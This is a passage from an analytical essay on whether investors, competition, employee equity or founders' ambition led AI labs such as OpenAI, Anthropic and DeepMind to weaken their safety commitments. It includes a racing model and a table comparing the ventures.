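With *n* teams, the general result is *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Five teams at full enmity choose a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. Two teams at half that enmity choose full safety. More information can increase the danger. If two teams at full enmity know their own capabilities, or each other's as well, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

These percentages follow from the chosen inputs and are not forecasts. The model assumes that the first AI settles everything, that every precaution slows a team down, and that teams decide how careful to be purely by calculating what they stand to gain. Real labs overtake one another every few months, and some customers will pay for a more reliable product. But the model shows that racing can lead teams to disaster even when they all want to avoid it and nobody owns shares. OpenAI's founders already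 wanted to beat Google when they relied on donors. Competition also explains the secrecy around GPT-4, and Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, at least as well as any known demand from an investor.

Investors can still make the race worse. By funding more labs, they increase the number of teams (*n*). Owning shares can increase the enmity between teams (*e*), because a shareholder may lose money when a rival succeeds, even if the rival's AI is safe. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams. OpenAI once promised to do this in an emergency, but Microsoft later obtained an effective veto over mergers.

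If rival labs agreed to slow down, how each lab responded could help separate the effect of competition from that of investor pressure. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs adopt common limits, based partly on how well a model predicts text before its later training. A lab would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's own figures. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also reports how much of its AI research is done by AI and how it allocates its computing power, and says it would expect these figures to change if labs coordinated their pace.

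If competition is the main obstacle, labs should accept safety limits once they can check that their rivals are keeping to them. If they still refuse, investor pressure or the founders' ambitions become more likely explanations. So far the labs have mostly exchanged data and proposals, which requires them to give up little.

### Employees and partners with a share in the profits

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* places most of the blame on "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers with large stakes in a startup's future profits. OpenAI and Anthropic limited the power of ordinary shareholders, but they also gave shares or profit rights to employees and suppliers they could not do without. An unhappy venture capitalist can complain or refuse to invest again, but a research team can leave and a cloud company can cut off the servers.

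Employees normally have reason to be cautious because they may lose their jobs if a gamble fails. AI researchers can easily find new jobs, so those who hold shares have a lot to gain from risk and little to lose. A share sale in early 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Suppliers can also lose market value if they seem to fall behind. Samsung's fell by over $120 billion when its shareholders feared it was losing the AI race, so Microsoft had reason to protect its position at OpenAI even apart from its claim on OpenAI's profits.

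For employees, the pressure seems to come largely from VC-style pay. Startups pay in shares because they lack cash and banks rarely lend to them, and employees can turn those shares into money only if investors will buy them. Replacing the shares with cash would be expensive, and a lab would have to raise that cash from someone. Cottier and colleagues estimated that, for four large models, research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of development costs with equity included and 19% to 33% without it.

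Employees sometimes object to their company's decisions even when they own its shares. DeepMind researchers paid partly in Google shares protested against the Pentagon deal. One contract makes little difference to Google's share price, whereas OpenAI's employees stood to lose most of the value of their shares if the company fell apart in November 2023. Employees may be less willing to object when more of their wealth depends on one lab's growth, whoever funds it. Microsoft's influence is a separate case, because OpenAI would have depended on its servers even if Microsoft had held no claim on profits.

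*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests giving employees more shares when the company meets safety goals. But it notes that safety is hard to measure, and that such awards usually pay out after three years, while some dangers might take decades to appear. Another proposal is to raise cash for salaries by selling bonds that convert into shares if the company abandons its mission, though few investors may want to buy them. The chapter says it "can only speculate" about whether OpenAI's board misread its employees and Microsoft.

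### Founders' own ambition

Some founders may have weakened their promises because they wanted their companies to grow. In *The throne vs. the kingdom*, Wasserman (2017) analyzed surveys of 6,130 American startups from 2005 to 2012, recording whether the founder was still chief executive and still controlled the board. Each form of control the founder had given up was associated with a 17% to 22% higher valuation, but only in companies at least three years old. Venture capital was associated with less founder control and a higher valuation, while angel investment was associated with more founder control and a lower valuation.

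In an earlier article, *The founder's dilemma* (2008), Wasserman described this as a choice between being "rich" and being "king". A founder who chooses to be rich may give investors the power to drop a safety commitment, even if none of them demanded that power. Brockman's private notes show that, before OpenAI had outside investors, he was thinking about becoming a billionaire.

Founders who choose control over money do not necessarily keep their promises either. Wasserman measured what companies were worth and how much they raised, not whether they kept to a mission. Anthropic's founders were still running the company when it dropped its promise to pause. They have also largely escaped Wasserman's trade-off between money and control, since investors valued Anthropic at hundreds of billions of dollars without taking control from them. And some AGI founders seem to have cared less about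 money or titles than about building the technology themselves. Hassabis, for example, turned down both a larger payout from Facebook and a pact to cooperate with OpenAI.

*Risk-Seeking Governance*, by the law professors Broughman and Wansley (2023), gives a good reason not to blame founders alone. A founder has most of her wealth and career in one company, while a VC fund spreads its money over many, so she should be the more cautious of the two. To persuade her to take more risk, VCs offer benefits such as the chance to sell some of her shares early, job security when the company struggles and a soft landing if it fails.

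The VCs' preferred shares also encourage founders to take risks. Broughman explains in his summary of *Risk-Seeking Governance* that these shares reduce the founder's payout from a disappointing sale and increase her portion of the returns from a huge one. A founder's apparent ambition may therefore be partly a response to the deal she signed. People outside the company bear some of the risk without being compensated for it.

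This is a theory based on a hypothetical contract, and several AGI founders were already willing to take large risks. Goertzel was ready to release a self-improving AI after his investors had gone. VCs also have reason to fund people who already want to take such risks. If they did, investors helped decide which ambitious people got to build AGI, even though they did not create that ambition.

### The ventures side by side

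| Venture | Main funders | Safety commitment | What changed | Strongest evidence that funders caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webmind | Wealthy individuals and a small VC firm | None known | Moved from financial software to sorting documents, then closed | Goertzel said investors valued internet companies more highly, but this concerned products |
| Singularity Institute (MIRI) | Donors | Make superhuman AI friendly | Moved from building AI to safety theory, and later kept most research private | Little; the 2013 shift towards research matched Tallinn's preference |
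| Adaptive A.I. | Private investors and customers | Advisers on safety | General research halted | Voss recalled that investors did not share his aim |
| Numenta | Its founders and other private backers | None known | Research continued | None |
| DeepMind | VC and angels, then Google | No military use; an independent board for AGI | Board met once; Google agreed to Pentagon use | Google, as owner, refused to share control and signed the Pentagon deal |
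| Vicarious | Private investors | Charter that let directors put a purpose ahead of profit | Moved to industrial robots, then sold | None documented |
| OpenAI | Donors, then Microsoft, VCs and SoftBank | Mission ahead of profit; computing for safety research | Removed profit caps; safety team got far less than promised | Funding terms that depended on restructuring; Murati's notes on a revenue target |
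| Anthropic | Tallinn, then VCs, Amazon and Google | Pause training if safeguards fell behind | Dropped the promise to pause unilaterally | No known demand; large spending commitments make a pause costly |

OpenAI is the only company where written funding terms link investors to a change in corporate structure, and even there managers wanted much the same change. No comparable document links investors to the shortage of computing power on OpenAI's safety team. At DeepMind, the funder responsible was a corporate owner that never needed to sell its stake.

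### The limits of the evidence

Only three of these companies, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, made detailed safety commitments and raised or received very large sums, and the three are connected. Musk funded both DeepMind and OpenAI, Tallinn invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. The companies also shared beliefs and learned from one another's quarrels, so they provide less evidence than three unrelated companies would.

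The effect of investor pressure is hard to isolate because funders were not assigned to labs at random. Founders who worried about AI looked for investors who shared the worry, and then needed more money than those investors had. Computing costs, competition and outside investment also rose together after 2019, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects. Google DeepMind offers a partial check because it faced the same rivals as OpenAI but had no VC fund waiting to sell, and its restrictions still did not last. That is evidence against venture capital's deadlines being the only cause, but Google had its own products and shareholders to protect.

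OpenAI may look more influenced by investors than Anthropic or DeepMind partly because it had to hand over its files in a lawsuit. Musk's case made public years of emails, private notes and Microsoft planning documents. No such collection exists for Anthropic, or for DeepMind's negotiations with Google.

The verdict did not settle whose account of OpenAI's motives was right, and the people who testified had a lot at stake. Musk had founded a competing company, xAI, in 2023 (Legum 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*), and Brockman was defending his own fortune.

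Founders' recollections are weaker evidence than letters and contracts, and for the smaller ventures there is often nothing to check them against.

Ventures that left no records could change the answer most, because investors may have refused to fund the founders who made the strictest safety promises. Chen and Mezzanotti's method of starting from Delaware's company register could find some of these ventures, but only those that had incorporated and written safety into a charter.
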